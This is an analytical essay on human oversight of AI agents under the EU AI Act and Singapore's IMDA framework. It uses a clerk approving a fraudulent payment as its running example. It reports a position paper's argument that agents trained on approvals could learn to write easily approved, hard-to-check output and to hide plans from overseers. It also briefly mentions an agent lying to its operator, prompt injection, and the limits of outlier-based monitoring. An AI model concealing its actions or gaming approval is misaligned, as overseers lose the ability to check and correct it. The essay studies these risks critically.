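Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies build agents makes oversight worse over time. Users have to supervise an agent while doing their own work, and the agent produces more material than anyone can read. Like Bainbridge, they expect overseeing the agent to erode the user's own skills.

They also describe how training could make this worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. A tired user approves confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training on those approvals would reward the agent for writing more of them. Later versions of the agent would be easier to approve and harder to check, though nobody had intended it.

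This is a position paper and does not demonstrate the loop in any real system. Some of its evidence for mental decline is also only distantly related to approving an agent's actions, such as an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The authors reply that a search engine only returns results, whereas an agent acts on the user's approval, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their faults. The second point is stronger, because users can't learn to expect an error that an update has only just introduced.

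If they are even partly right, Article 14 has a gap. It regulates the system as the provider supplies it, but an overseer who understood the agent well on the first day may have stopped reading its requests a year later. IMDA's framework, which is not legally binding, comes closer to addressing this. It advises organisations to keep auditing their overseers by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how fast they respond.

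### An overseer whom someone deceives on purpose

Article 14 does not mention deliberate manipulation of the overseer. If it did cover the clerk's agent, it would help her only a little with the Friday payment:

| What Article 14 would give her | Use against forged bank details |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the agent's limits | Some, if she learns that it cannot tell who really wrote an email |
| Awareness of automation bias | Some, but the supplier's deadline would still worry her |
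| Help in interpreting the output | Little, because the prompt correctly describes the payment |
| Power to refuse or stop it | None until she suspects something |

A lawyer could argue, though not strongly, that Article 14 also requires providers to design approval prompts that still work when someone is lying to the operator. The article requires *effective* oversight, including under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and fraud against people who approve payments is foreseeable. The argument is a stretch because the fraudster is misusing the operator more than the system.

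Two other parts of the Act come closer to addressing deception of the operator. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, which would probably cover prompt injection but not a phone call to the clerk. Article 5 bans AI systems that use deceptive or purposely manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban is already in force and applies to AI systems of every risk level. It might therefore cover an agent that lies to its operator to get approval, but it is unclear how it would apply to a company if a criminal hijacked its agent.

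The guidance and research largely overlook attackers who deceive or threaten the human overseer. The EDPS does consider attackers, but in its example they put stickers on road signs to fool a self-driving car, and it presents the human as the remedy. It also describes pressure on operators, but only from their own organisations. Laux and Ruschemeier analyse a bias that needs no attacker. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* comes closest, warning that an agent could learn what its overseer is unlikely to inspect and choose its plans, explanations or timing accordingly. But that is concealment by the agent, and a clerk may also face threats or an emergency invented by an outsider.

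IMDA suggests looking for "outlier" overseers, whose decisions differ sharply from the norm, as a sign of compromised oversight. This could expose someone who has taken a bribe or stopped reading the prompts. It would probably miss a clerk who has been deceived. If she answers 50 prompts a week, one fraudulent approval changes her approval rate for the year by about 0.04 percentage points. In an office where everyone else approves nearly everything, the check might also flag the one careful overseer, who telephones suppliers before approving.
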